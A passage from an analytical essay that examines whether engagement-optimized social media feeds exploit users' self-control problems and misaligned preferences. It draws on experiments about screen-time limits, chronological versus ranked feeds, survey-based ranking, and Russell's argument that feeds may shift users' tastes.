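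One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens for 30 minutes whenever the app starts with the singer, and for 10 minutes when it starts with calm music. The singer is worth 8 to her and calm music 10. If she accepts both every time, the app gets more listening time by playing the singer. To make calm music the better option for the app, she must accept the singer less than a third of the time, so that offering the singer yields less than 10 minutes on average.

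If most listeners prefer the singer, her best way of steering the app is to refuse outright. She gives up 8 now and gains 2 each time the app plays calm music from then on. She breaks even after four such occasions, so refusing pays only if she is planning over more than five steps, counting the refusal itself. In general, if r_b is the reward from what she really wants and r_a the reward from the tempting item, her planning horizon must exceed

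r_b/(r_b − r_a).

With a shorter horizon, her best policy is to accept the singer every time. Shirali describes such users as aligned to the algorithm's objective, when they had hoped the algorithm would align to theirs. Their losses keep growing, while a user with a longer horizon takes a fixed loss once.

The closer the two rewards are, the further ahead the user needs to look. She would need to look only two steps ahead if the singer were worth 5, but ten if the singer were worth 9. People may therefore correct a feed that is badly wrong but put up indefinitely with one that is slightly wrong, even though the small losses add up.

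How much she has to give up also depends on other users. If enough of them share her taste and would refuse to listen to the singer, the algorithm starts with calm music and she gives up nothing. People whose tastes are unusual for that app do have to give something up. They could organise. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses groups that agree to give high ratings to items they would otherwise have left at zero. A platform that values total engagement gains from this because the extra ratings count as engagement. It has less reason to welcome a lone user who steers the algorithm by refusing to listen.

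Shirali proposes adding a button that takes a little effort to press and brings the user no direct reward. Pressing it signals to the algorithm what she wants, so she can still listen to the singer up to a third of the time instead of refusing completely. If pressing it lowers her utility by 0.5, the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to about 3.9. X's "not interested" option works roughly this way.

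Shirali writes that a small signal can reduce the burden significantly, but by his formula it helps least where the temptation is strongest. If the singer held her for 100 minutes instead of 30, she could listen only a tenth of the time while sending the signal, and the horizon would fall only slightly, to about 4.9 steps. If the singer held her for 12 minutes, the horizon would fall to about 1.9 steps.

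The results also assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows every type of user's policy. A real user might have to refuse something several times before the feed changed, and so would give up more. The results also assume that system 2 fully controls whether an item starts, but the man in bed lost that control at about ten past eleven. Shirali counts everything system 1 watches after system 2 agrees to start as a single item, so the man's whole hour is one item, and he can refuse it only when he opens the app.

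## Do people use social media more than they want to?

Answering this question requires records of both people's plans and their behaviour, but platforms don't record plans. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both in an experiment, which they detailed in the working paper *Digital Addiction* (2021) and later summarised in *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief published by the Brookings Institution.

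The three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and the average participant spent a combined 153 minutes a day on them. At the start, 42% said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

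For three weeks, the researchers paid a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use of the six apps. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the control group. The group still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes (about 8%) less in the three weeks after that. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that using less now makes a person inclined to use less later.

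The researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app closed when the time ran out. Some participants could extend the limit immediately, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Nobody earned anything by setting a limit, but 89% set limits tight enough that they would have reduced their earlier use. Over twelve weeks, the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

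Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which is stronger evidence of a self-control problem than regret reported in a survey. Anyone who relies on revealed preference has to explain why the same person would choose both to watch and to be stopped from watching.

The evidence has weaknesses. The surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched the amount of use they had called ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that merely offering the tool would have had less effect. About four in ten participants wouldn't give up any money to keep the tool. Before the experiment, only 5% of the people surveyed used an app to limit their phone use, which is odd if so many wanted one. They may not have known about such apps or may have found them too easy to override, but the wasted time also may not have bothered them much.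 About half the time the limits saved on the six apps went to other apps on the same phone.

Participants foresaw most of their overuse. The control group underestimated its future use by only 6 minutes a day, or 4%. This gives some support to the two-system model's assumption that users anticipate their lapses, which seemed implausible in the case of the man in bed. But the researchers had just told participants how much they had used the apps in the previous three weeks, and offered them money for accurate predictions. Someone can also predict his daily average well and still misjudge, at eleven o'clock, when he will put the phone down.

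### From 22 minutes to 31%

The experiment's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits reduced use by about half that amount, and the rest is estimated with a model.

In the model, people decide in advance how much time on the apps is worth to them. When the moment comes, temptation makes each hour seem worth a certain amount more. Allcott and colleagues estimate that amount in dollars by comparing the two treatments. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so if the response is proportional, each dollar cuts it by about 22 minutes. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, as much as a payment of about $1.09 an hour would have, so the temptation is worth about that much.

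The next step is to add habit. The model treats past use as a stock that makes people want to use the apps more. If x is use in a three-week period and s is the stock at its start, the stock at the start of the next period is

ρ(s + x),

where ρ is the share that carries over. The payment effect faded from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12, from which the researchers estimate that ρ is about 0.30. An extra minute of daily use in one period directly adds about 0.34 minutes in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of about 0.49.

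A lasting cut of one minute therefore leads to a further cut of 0.49 minutes through weaker habits. That cut weakens habits too, and so on. If the limits remove 24.3 minutes and the process runs its course, the total is

24.3/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day.

The model's predictions for average daily use show how much of the estimate depends on habit:

| | With self-control problems | Without self-control problems |
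|---|---|---|
| With habit formation | 153 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Without habit formation | 78 minutes | 54 minutes |

Habit accounts for more social media use than temptation does, but habit isn't necessarily bad. People may return to an app because they have learned to use it well or have made friends there. But habit makes a self-control problem worse, because time that people didn't mean to spend on an app also strengthens the habit.

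The 48-minute estimate depends on several assumptions. The researchers assume that the limits removed all temptation, although many participants extended theirs. If participants had kept to them, the limits would have cut about 44 minutes a day from their earlier use of Facebook, browsers, YouTube and Instagram alone, twice the reduction the researchers observed across all six apps. If people extended their limits out of weakness, the estimate is too low. If they had good reasons, such as a long conversation with a friend, the limits were too strict and the observed reduction is the better guide. The researchers also assume that use changes linearly with price, that habits fade at a constant rate, and that one person's use doesn't affect anyone else's.

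If the habit calculation were right, the limits should have had a growing effect as habits weakened, but their effect shrank slightly, from about 24 minutes a day to 19 in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that participants may have lost some motivation, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. Unlike the measured 16%, the 31% is a projection of what would happen if self-control problems disappeared for good.

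The projection could still be too low. Most of the researchers' alternative methods give a larger figure, as does adjusting the sample to resemble the US population. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic and before short videos had spread to most platforms. TikTok wasn't one of the six apps, so the study didn't test the kind of feed that keeps the man in bed awake.

### Who loses, and how much

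The effect varies widely around the average. According to Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than an hour for 32% and more than 100 minutes for 13%. So the conflict between short-term and long-term preferences affects many people, but hardly matters for about a fifth of users. A platform that reduced everyone's viewing by 31% would therefore restrict many people who have little or no self-control problem.

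The effects on well-being were small. The paid group's score on a questionnaire rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The group with limits gained 0.04, which could have been chance. Participants mainly reported concentrating better and being less easily distracted. Neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

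Stopping altogether doesn't seem to help much more. In an earlier experiment by Allcott and other co-authors, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks gained 0.09 standard deviations on a similar index. In a later one, people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram for five additional weeks gained about 0.05. Psychological treatments such as self-help and group training have about two and a half to four times the effect of the four-week deactivation. All these experiments lasted weeks, so they can't show what years of lower use would do.

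The model gives a similarly modest loss in dollar terms. The first minute beyond someone's plan leaves them almost no worse off, while the last leaves them worse off at a rate of about $1.09 an hour, so the average loss is about half that rate. Over 24.3 extra minutes a day, the loss comes to 22 cents a day, or $4.62 in three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 that participants would give up to keep the limits. Allcott and colleagues put the total loss for American users at about $20 billion a year.

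People also get a lot from these platforms. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) asked nearly 20,000 American users how much they would need to be paid to give up a platform for a month. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that they would pay a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts and would check that they had. The average amount ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook, whereas the loss from overuse in the earlier experiment comes to under $7 a month.

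People can therefore use an app too much and still be better off with it than without it, as Allcott and colleagues stress. The two-system model predicts the same for a visit that goes on too long but is still worth making. This counts against the view that feeds simply harm their users, but Altman's complaint can still be true of someone who would rather keep the app.

### How much of the overuse is due to ranking?

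The comparison with AI depends on the recommender system causing at least some of the overuse. The experiment with payments and limits can't show whether it does, because when an app closed, the participant lost the ranked posts, endless scroll, autoplay and access to friends all at once. Facebook use fell most, followed by use of web browsers, which aren't feeds, although people can read feeds in them.

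Other researchers have let people stay on the platform but changed how their feeds were ranked. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) took a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election and moved them to feeds that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms than users who kept the normal ranking. So the normal ranking clearly increased use, at least on Facebook and Instagram in 2020.

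A more recent experiment on X found a smaller and less certain effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X already let users choose between the two, so the researchers could study switches in both directions. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised an index of self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of the people who made this switch said afterwards that they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

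Switching ranking on seemed to have a larger effect than switching it off, but the margins of error overlap, and the two effects could be the same size. One reason to expect a difference is that the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and they kept following them after ranking was switched off. Their chronological feeds therefore differed from the ones they would have had without the algorithm, so experiments that switch ranking off may understate its total effect.

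Meta has also given figures for improvements to ranking, which are more relevant to Altman's argument than a comparison with no ranking. *Instagram And Facebook See Uplift From Increased AI Use* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reports Meta's claim that better AI had increased time spent by 8% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram. If people use each app for around 30 minutes a day, that would be roughly two extra minutes per app. Meta made the claim while reporting its results to investors, and the figures don't show whether users were glad of the extra time.

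Even a perfect experiment on ranking couldn't neatly divide the overuse between ranking and the app's other features. *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making*, which describes a two-week trial with Chinese undergraduates, notes that personalised feeds come with autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll. Ranking and these features may also strengthen one another. A very strong clip at minute nine has much less effect if the app stops after every clip and asks whether to continue, and endless scrolling is easy to give up when the clips are dull. If removing either the ranking or the scroll would have made the man in bed stop on time, each is in one sense responsible for the whole overrun, and the shares add up to more than 100%.

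The larger gap is that these experiments on ranking measured how much time people spent, but not how much they had planned to spend. Suppose a chronological feed cut the 153 minutes to 138. Those 15 minutes might all come from the 48 that people didn't want, and then ranking would account for nearly a third of the overuse. Or they might all be minutes that people had planned and enjoyed. Ranking can even save time, as it would if it put the wedding photographs at the top for the woman looking for her friend's pictures.

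Researchers could settle much of this by offering the same limit tool to groups with different rankings and checking whether people with the more engaging ranking set stricter limits or paid more to keep them. Without such evidence, the fourth premise of Altman's argument, that optimisation exploits the conflict between short-term and long-term preferences, is plausible but unproven. The experiments separately support its two parts, that people use these apps more than they planned to and that ranking increases use.

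### Staying because everyone else does

People can also be stuck on a platform without any lapse of self-control. Suppose a student would want $40 to leave an app while her classmates stayed, because she would miss their jokes and invitations. She might also pay $10 for the whole class to leave together. These numbers are invented, but Bursztyn and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2025 study that Allcott and colleagues describe. The platforms appeared to benefit users when the researchers considered only the users themselves. Once they counted the harm that users impose on people who stay away, the benefit turned into a loss. Some users would prefer that the platform didn't exist, but they stay because leaving alone would be worse.

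The student's short-term and long-term preferences agree. She wants to be on the app tonight, and she doesn't regret it the next morning, because everyone else was there. A limit on her own use would just make her miss more, so she wouldn't set one, and the experiment with limits wouldn't detect her problem. Altman's definition of alignment covers collective problems like hers, but his example leaves them out.

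Aral and colleagues asked people how much they would need to be paid to leave Facebook for a month. Almost everyone they knew was going to stay, so the answers measure what a person loses by leaving while others remain. They add up to between $53 billion and $215 billion a year for each platform in the United States, but the country wouldn't necessarily lose that much if the platform closed for everybody.

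How much friends matter varies by platform. Aral and colleagues estimate that users' own connections account for about 24% of the value users get from Facebook and 8% of the value they get from X. These estimates leave out the general benefit of being on a platform that many other people use. For example, a student who leaves an app that mostly shows videos by strangers might lose touch with few friends but still be unable to follow what everyone at school is talking about.

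The trap and the self-control problem can reinforce each other. If one student stays on the app an hour longer than she meant to, she posts and replies more, which gives her classmates a reason to use it too. Their extra use becomes a habit. Allcott and colleagues leave this out of their model and think including it would increase the effect of self-control problems.

Breaking the trap requires people to act together. Under an American scheme called Wait Until 8th, parents pledge not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when most children are about 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same school year have signed. That condition would be unnecessary if parents only wanted help with their own resolve. More than 145,000 families have joined.

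## Do feeds show what users would choose on reflection?

How long people stay on an app is a separate question from whether it shows them the right posts. The man in bed may lose an hour to clips, each of which he likes, while someone who keeps to ten minutes may spend them on posts they would rather not have seen. The most direct way to check whether an algorithm picks the right posts is to collect the ones it ranks at the top, mix in others it didn't choose, and ask the user about each one.

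Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, many of whom took part more than once, and collected 1,730 pairs of timelines. For each pair, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had ranked for the user, and covered the page so the user couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both lists.

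Participants then went through all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered the tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and how it affected their view of each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

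The chronological list controls for users' choice of whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will have an angry timeline under any ranking. But if the ranked list is angrier than the latest tweets from those accounts, the choice of accounts can't be the whole explanation.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
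| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers want tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers want tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

Ranking raised the share of tweets hostile to the other side by about a third, from 8.5% to 11.6%. Readers can misjudge an author's mood, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels showed the same pattern.

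The team published its predictions before collecting the data, and only one failed. It had expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because it thought that Twitter keeps whatever brings people back and that people come back to things that make them feel good. Readers were happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

### A small gain and a small loss

Milli and colleagues did not predict whether users would want the ranked tweets. With yes counted as 1, indifference as 0 and no as −1, the average answer was 0.53 for the ranked list and 0.51 for the chronological one. For political tweets alone, it was 0.47 for the ranked list and 0.52 for the chronological one. Comparing each user's two lists, they estimated the effect of ranking at +0.023 for all tweets and −0.065 for political ones. This is equivalent to about two answers in a hundred changing from "indifferent"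 to "yes" overall, and six or seven in a hundred changing from "yes" to "indifferent" for political tweets.

These differences are small, though they would be somewhat larger if the lists hadn't shared nearly a quarter of their tweets. An average of about 0.5 means that users said yes to at least half of what they saw. The feed doesn't seem to be full of things people would reject if they thought about it, even when it comes to politics.

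But sorting by time is easy to beat, because it ignores users' tastes. Twitter's algorithm had a detailed record of each user's behaviour and an enormous pool of tweets to choose from, yet it did better by only two answers in a hundred. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform. The extra time therefore came with almost no gain in how much people said they wanted the tweets, and with a loss for political tweets.

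The participants weren't typical. About 77% were Democrats or leaned that way, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The political effects appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users, except that ranking didn't significantly improve left-leaning users' view of their own side. Ranking also influences whom people follow and what authors write, so it has probably affected the chronological list too and made the difference look smaller than it is.

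### Values in the questionnaire and values in the feed

A rating given straight after reading a tweet is still close to an immediate reaction. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instead asked 715 American users of X what matters to them in life. They recruited the participants in September and October 2024, matching the country's mix of ethnicity, gender and party. The questionnaire covered 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tolerance, tradition and achievement.

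A browser extension collected each participant's feed of posts from accounts they followed and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks. The researchers used a language model trained on human ratings to label the values each post expressed. They then estimated which values made the algorithm more likely to promote a post from a followed account into the ranked feed, an effect they call amplification.

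To compare the amplified values with a person's own, they put both in order and calculated a rank correlation. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values, the correlation (when there are no ties) is

1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

Suppose there were only four values, and a nurse ranked them as caring, tolerance, tradition and wealth. If the algorithm amplified tradition most, followed by tolerance, wealth and caring, the ranks would differ by 3 for caring, 0 for tolerance, 2 for tradition and 1 for wealth. The squares of these differences add up to 14, which gives a correlation of −0.4.

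People tend to follow accounts that share their values. The average correlation between participants' values and the posts from accounts they followed was 0.302, with no difference between the parties. The correlation between their values and what the algorithm amplified was −0.150, which means the algorithm had a weak tendency to amplify posts that conflicted with their values. This negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans.

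| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same in a repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values that users thought it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Users in both parties thought the feed fitted their values considerably better than it did. The values they believed it amplified had a weak positive correlation with their own, whereas the values it actually amplified in the main study had a negative one. A platform that asked users for their general impression would therefore have missed the mismatch.

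The negative correlation is easy to overinterpret. The amplification figures seem to describe the whole sample rather than each person's feed. X's algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, lawfulness and security, and to demote posts about caring and responsibility. These sample-wide figures will conflict with the answers of anyone who values caring above tradition, whatever X shows that person. The data also come from the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when posts about security and order may have been unusually common.

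### The part played by replies

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain why an algorithm trained on people's behaviour promotes things that don't fit their values, even if people follow, like and repost things that do. People often reply to posts because they object to them, and Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like. Only 6.8% of the actions in the study were replies, but if that weight still applied and every other action counted as a like, replies would have contributed about two thirds of the total score.

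In the proposed loop, a Democrat sees a post that offends her values and argues with it. The algorithm counts her reply as a sign of interest and shows her more posts like it, and she argues with those too. Republicans are less exposed to the loop because the posts they reply to fit their values slightly better than chance.

The evidence for this is thin. Epstein and colleagues could analyse 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 participants. If 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for replying are based on about 65 replies, split between two parties. The party gap might also arise because the posts with the most engagement across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. In that case, a Democrat who never replied to anything might still get a feed that suited her less. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

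Likes and reposts made up the great majority of engagement in the study, and they went to posts that fitted users' values. Stanford HAI goes further than the paper when it reports that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. If Epstein and colleagues are right, the problem is that a formula can give a rare and ambiguous action more influence than all the common ones.

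Some support for their explanation comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait and that X knew angry replies led people to see more of it. He said that in July 2026 X multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier made these claims in a social media post, with no published data to support them. If he is right, a large part of the mismatch came from misreading a single signal, and X could fix it while still optimizing for engagement.

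### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform could rank posts by users' survey answers instead of their clicks. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the twenty or so tweets each participant had rated and keeping the ten rated highest, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the resulting timeline had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, fewer partisan tweets and less hostility between the parties.

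Hostility fell in the new timeline mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and therefore fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Users were asking mainly to hear less from their opponents, rather than for a more civil debate.

The difference between engagement and survey answers may not simply be the difference between impulse and better judgment. In a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics, with ranking by stated preference showing people more posts from their own side. They suggest that favouring one's own party may be partly a deliberate preference.

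The researchers removed much of the problem with a small change. When a user gave the same answer for two tweets, they put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side. The effect was large because ties were common. A typical user said yes to at least half of about twenty tweets, nearly enough to fill all ten places, so the platform could pick among tweets the user wanted.

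Nobody scrolled through these timelines, so the simulation can't show how much engagement they would lose. Other evidence hints that the loss needn't be large. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking and that this can improve retention. They also cite a field experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved hostile political posts down people's feeds on X without reducing how much they liked and shared. The experiment had 1,256 participants, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, but it lasted only ten days, which is too short to see whether people gradually leave.

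### Letting users set the values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a feed that ranks posts directly by Schwartz's values. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each of the 19 values. The system adds up the weighted scores, as X's formula does, but the user sets the weights, from −1 to 1. If a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets a total of 3.

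In a first experiment, 141 people completed a values questionnaire and then saw pairs of feeds built from about 270 posts in their own X feeds. In each pair, one feed kept X's order and the other put posts expressing one of the person's top values first. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did so 89.7% of the time when the value was caring, but did no better than chance when it was respect, meaning not upsetting other people.

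In a second experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave 250 people sliders for all 19 values. People recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time when they had used one slider and 61.5% when they had used several. The drop matters in practice because few people care about only one value. If someone sets six sliders and can't tell the result from X's ordinary feed, they can't know whether the controls are working.

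The order of posts in the value-ranked feeds had almost no relationship to X's order. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the average agreement was 0.06, so any two posts had roughly a 53% chance of being in the same order in both. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect users' desired values. But low agreement doesn't show that users would be better off with the new ranking. A feed sorted by post length might disagree with X's order just as much, and that wouldn't be evidence that X was neglecting users' wishes about length.

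The researchers also asked participants only which feed contained more of a given value, not which one they would rather read, so it is unknown whether users would enjoy a feed like this or keep using it. The researchers acknowledge that what people want in a feed may differ from their personal values. For example, a man who values humility may come to X to see boxers insult each other before a fight. This is why the researchers let participants set the sliders themselves in the second experiment.

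### A quieter feed on Bluesky

William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues tested three feeds on Bluesky, a social network whose open design let them build the feeds themselves (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, 2026). About 2,000 American users each got one of the feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another by time. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", ranked the most prolific posters lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

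Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. The diversified feed consistently had less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement feed's users did.

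This is better evidence than any simulation could give, because the people reporting their enjoyment had been using the feed for weeks. It is less informative about what a platform would lose by replacing its engagement feed. The study's engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared compared with the other two, so it is a poor substitute for one that a company has tuned through years of A/B tests. Participants also had to use Bluesky throughout the eight weeks, which made them less free than ordinary users to leave if they were dissatisfied. Bluesky's users lean left, too, so the feed had fewer arguments between supporters of opposing parties to select from than a feed on X would.

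### Six months on three platforms

The largest test so far, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results for users' enjoyment. It involved 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Participants got either the platform's own ranking or one of five alternatives, which a browser extension applied by rearranging the top 30 to 50 posts before the user saw them.

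Two of these pushed up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of the two also pushed down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with posts that went against party stereotypes, such as those in which liberals took a conservative position. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The last added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

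On average, the five changes slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and their well-being didn't change.

People spent slightly longer on X feeds that researchers had altered to try to reduce hostility, even though the researchers could only rearrange and swap posts on desktop computers. This is surprising if X's feed is designed to hold attention. Either X's ranker wasn't very good at increasing time spent, or it was optimized for something else, such as replies.

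Users had slightly worse experiences, so we cannot assume they would choose a kinder feed. They may have missed the jokes and gossip that news replaced, or found posts from the other side tiresome even when they were polite. The result pools five quite different rankings, so it is hard to tell which ones people minded. Stray and colleagues also designed most of the rankings to improve relations between the parties rather than to match users' wishes, and a citizen might accept a slightly duller feed for that reason without enjoying it.

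### A survey answer is also a proxy

Milli and colleagues take the low ratings for political tweets as evidence that the algorithm exploits automatic biases, since deliberate choice can't explain its selections. The ratings are evidence against the idea that ranking simply gives people what they want, but they fit the complaint that the algorithm optimizes a wrong proxy better than the complaint that it exploits a weakness.

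Suppose a school governor sees a false claim about the local school, thinks about it, writes a careful correction, and is still glad the next morning that she did. If a researcher asks whether she wants more posts like that one, she says no. A ranker that counts her reply as interest will wrongly predict that she wants more such posts, even though she replied after reflection and not on impulse.

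The man in bed is the opposite case. If a survey asked him about each clip, he might say he wanted to see nearly all of them because they are funny, and his feed would score very well. His complaint is about the hour, not any particular clip. A platform could therefore satisfy every preference he states about posts without helping his self-control problem.

People can also dislike a post without having a long-term preference against seeing it. About 36% of participants in the Twitter audit said they mainly used Twitter to stay informed. Such a user may be upset by a report of a massacre and still think they ought to know about it. The survey asked about "tweets like" the one on the screen, so a user who answered no might have been objecting to the author, the subject, the tone or the news itself. The ranking algorithm showed people angrier political tweets, and they may have rated some of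 these lower because they were unpleasant to read, rather than because they thought the tweets didn't belong in the feed.

The survey setting may also have affected the answers. Participants were paid $10 to spend about half an hour answering several questions about each of some twenty tweets. They may have got tired, or said what they thought a sensible person would say. Economists have usually trusted choices over surveys because of such worries. An answer given seconds after reading an opponent's tweet may also be as much of a reflex as a click. In a calmer moment, the same reader might want to hear from the other side more often. Epstein told 404 Media that he suspects many people care about seeing diverse content, but he has no data on this, and none of the 19 values quite covers it.

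The value scores in the system that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built also don't distinguish posts that contradict a value from posts that have nothing to do with it. A weather forecast and a post mocking refugees both get 0 for caring, so a user can push the second one down only by finding some other value that it expresses.

Survey answers would also become less reliable once a platform used them to rank posts. In the audit, nobody gained anything when a reader answered yes. If those answers decided what millions of people saw, authors would learn to write posts that get a yes, and the ranker would favour posts for which it overestimated the chance of one. Posts that tell readers they were right all along would probably do well. Combining answers with clicks should help, since a post would have to score misleadingly well on both to be ranked too high.

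A more convincing test would ask people to choose between whole feeds rather than single posts. X already lets users switch to a chronological feed, but staying with the ranked one is weak evidence that they prefer it, because many have probably never tried the alternative and can stay without thinking about it. Researchers could instead give people each feed for a month, then have them choose one for the next month and decide how much they would pay for it. Someone who dislikes a third of the political posts in the ranked feed might still pay to keep it for everything else.

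## Do feeds change what people want?

Letting people choose between feeds after a month with each is a fair test only if the month hasn't changed what they want. Russell argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that feeds do change what people want. zdgroff (2021) quotes the passage at length in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*

Russell considers an algorithm that maximises the probability that a user clicks on what it shows. He says the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like, because a feed can reliably supply a predictable user with things to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so making people more extreme would get the algorithm more clicks. He lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially,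 the end of the European Union among the consequences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, trace their research to a sentence in this passage that compares the algorithm to a rational entity that learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind.

A platform can earn more from a user whose wants are predictable. Suppose someone wants cookery on half his evenings and politics on the other half, in no particular pattern. A feed with room for one post shows him what he wants half the time. If he comes to want politics every evening, it can do so every time. But predictability alone isn't enough, because someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and earns the platform nothing.

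Russell's passage combines three claims: that a feed would gain by changing people's tastes, that its algorithm can find and make such changes, and that this has already happened. The first is the easiest to establish.

### Three rounds

Suppose a feed shows one post per round. A familiar post gets an average of 0.6 clicks. A new kind of post averages 0.3 clicks the first time and 0.9 afterwards, because seeing it changes the user's taste.

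| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar posts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| New kind | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

A myopic system picks the familiar post because 0.6 is more than 0.3. The user's taste then stays the same, so the system makes the same choice in every round. A system that maximises the three-round total picks the new kind, because its total is 2.1, against 1.8 for the familiar post. Over two rounds the totals are equal, at 1.2. The result also depends on how much the system discounts later clicks. If each round counts for γ times as much as the one before, the system picks the new kind only when γ + γ² is greater than 1, which means γ must be above about 0.62.

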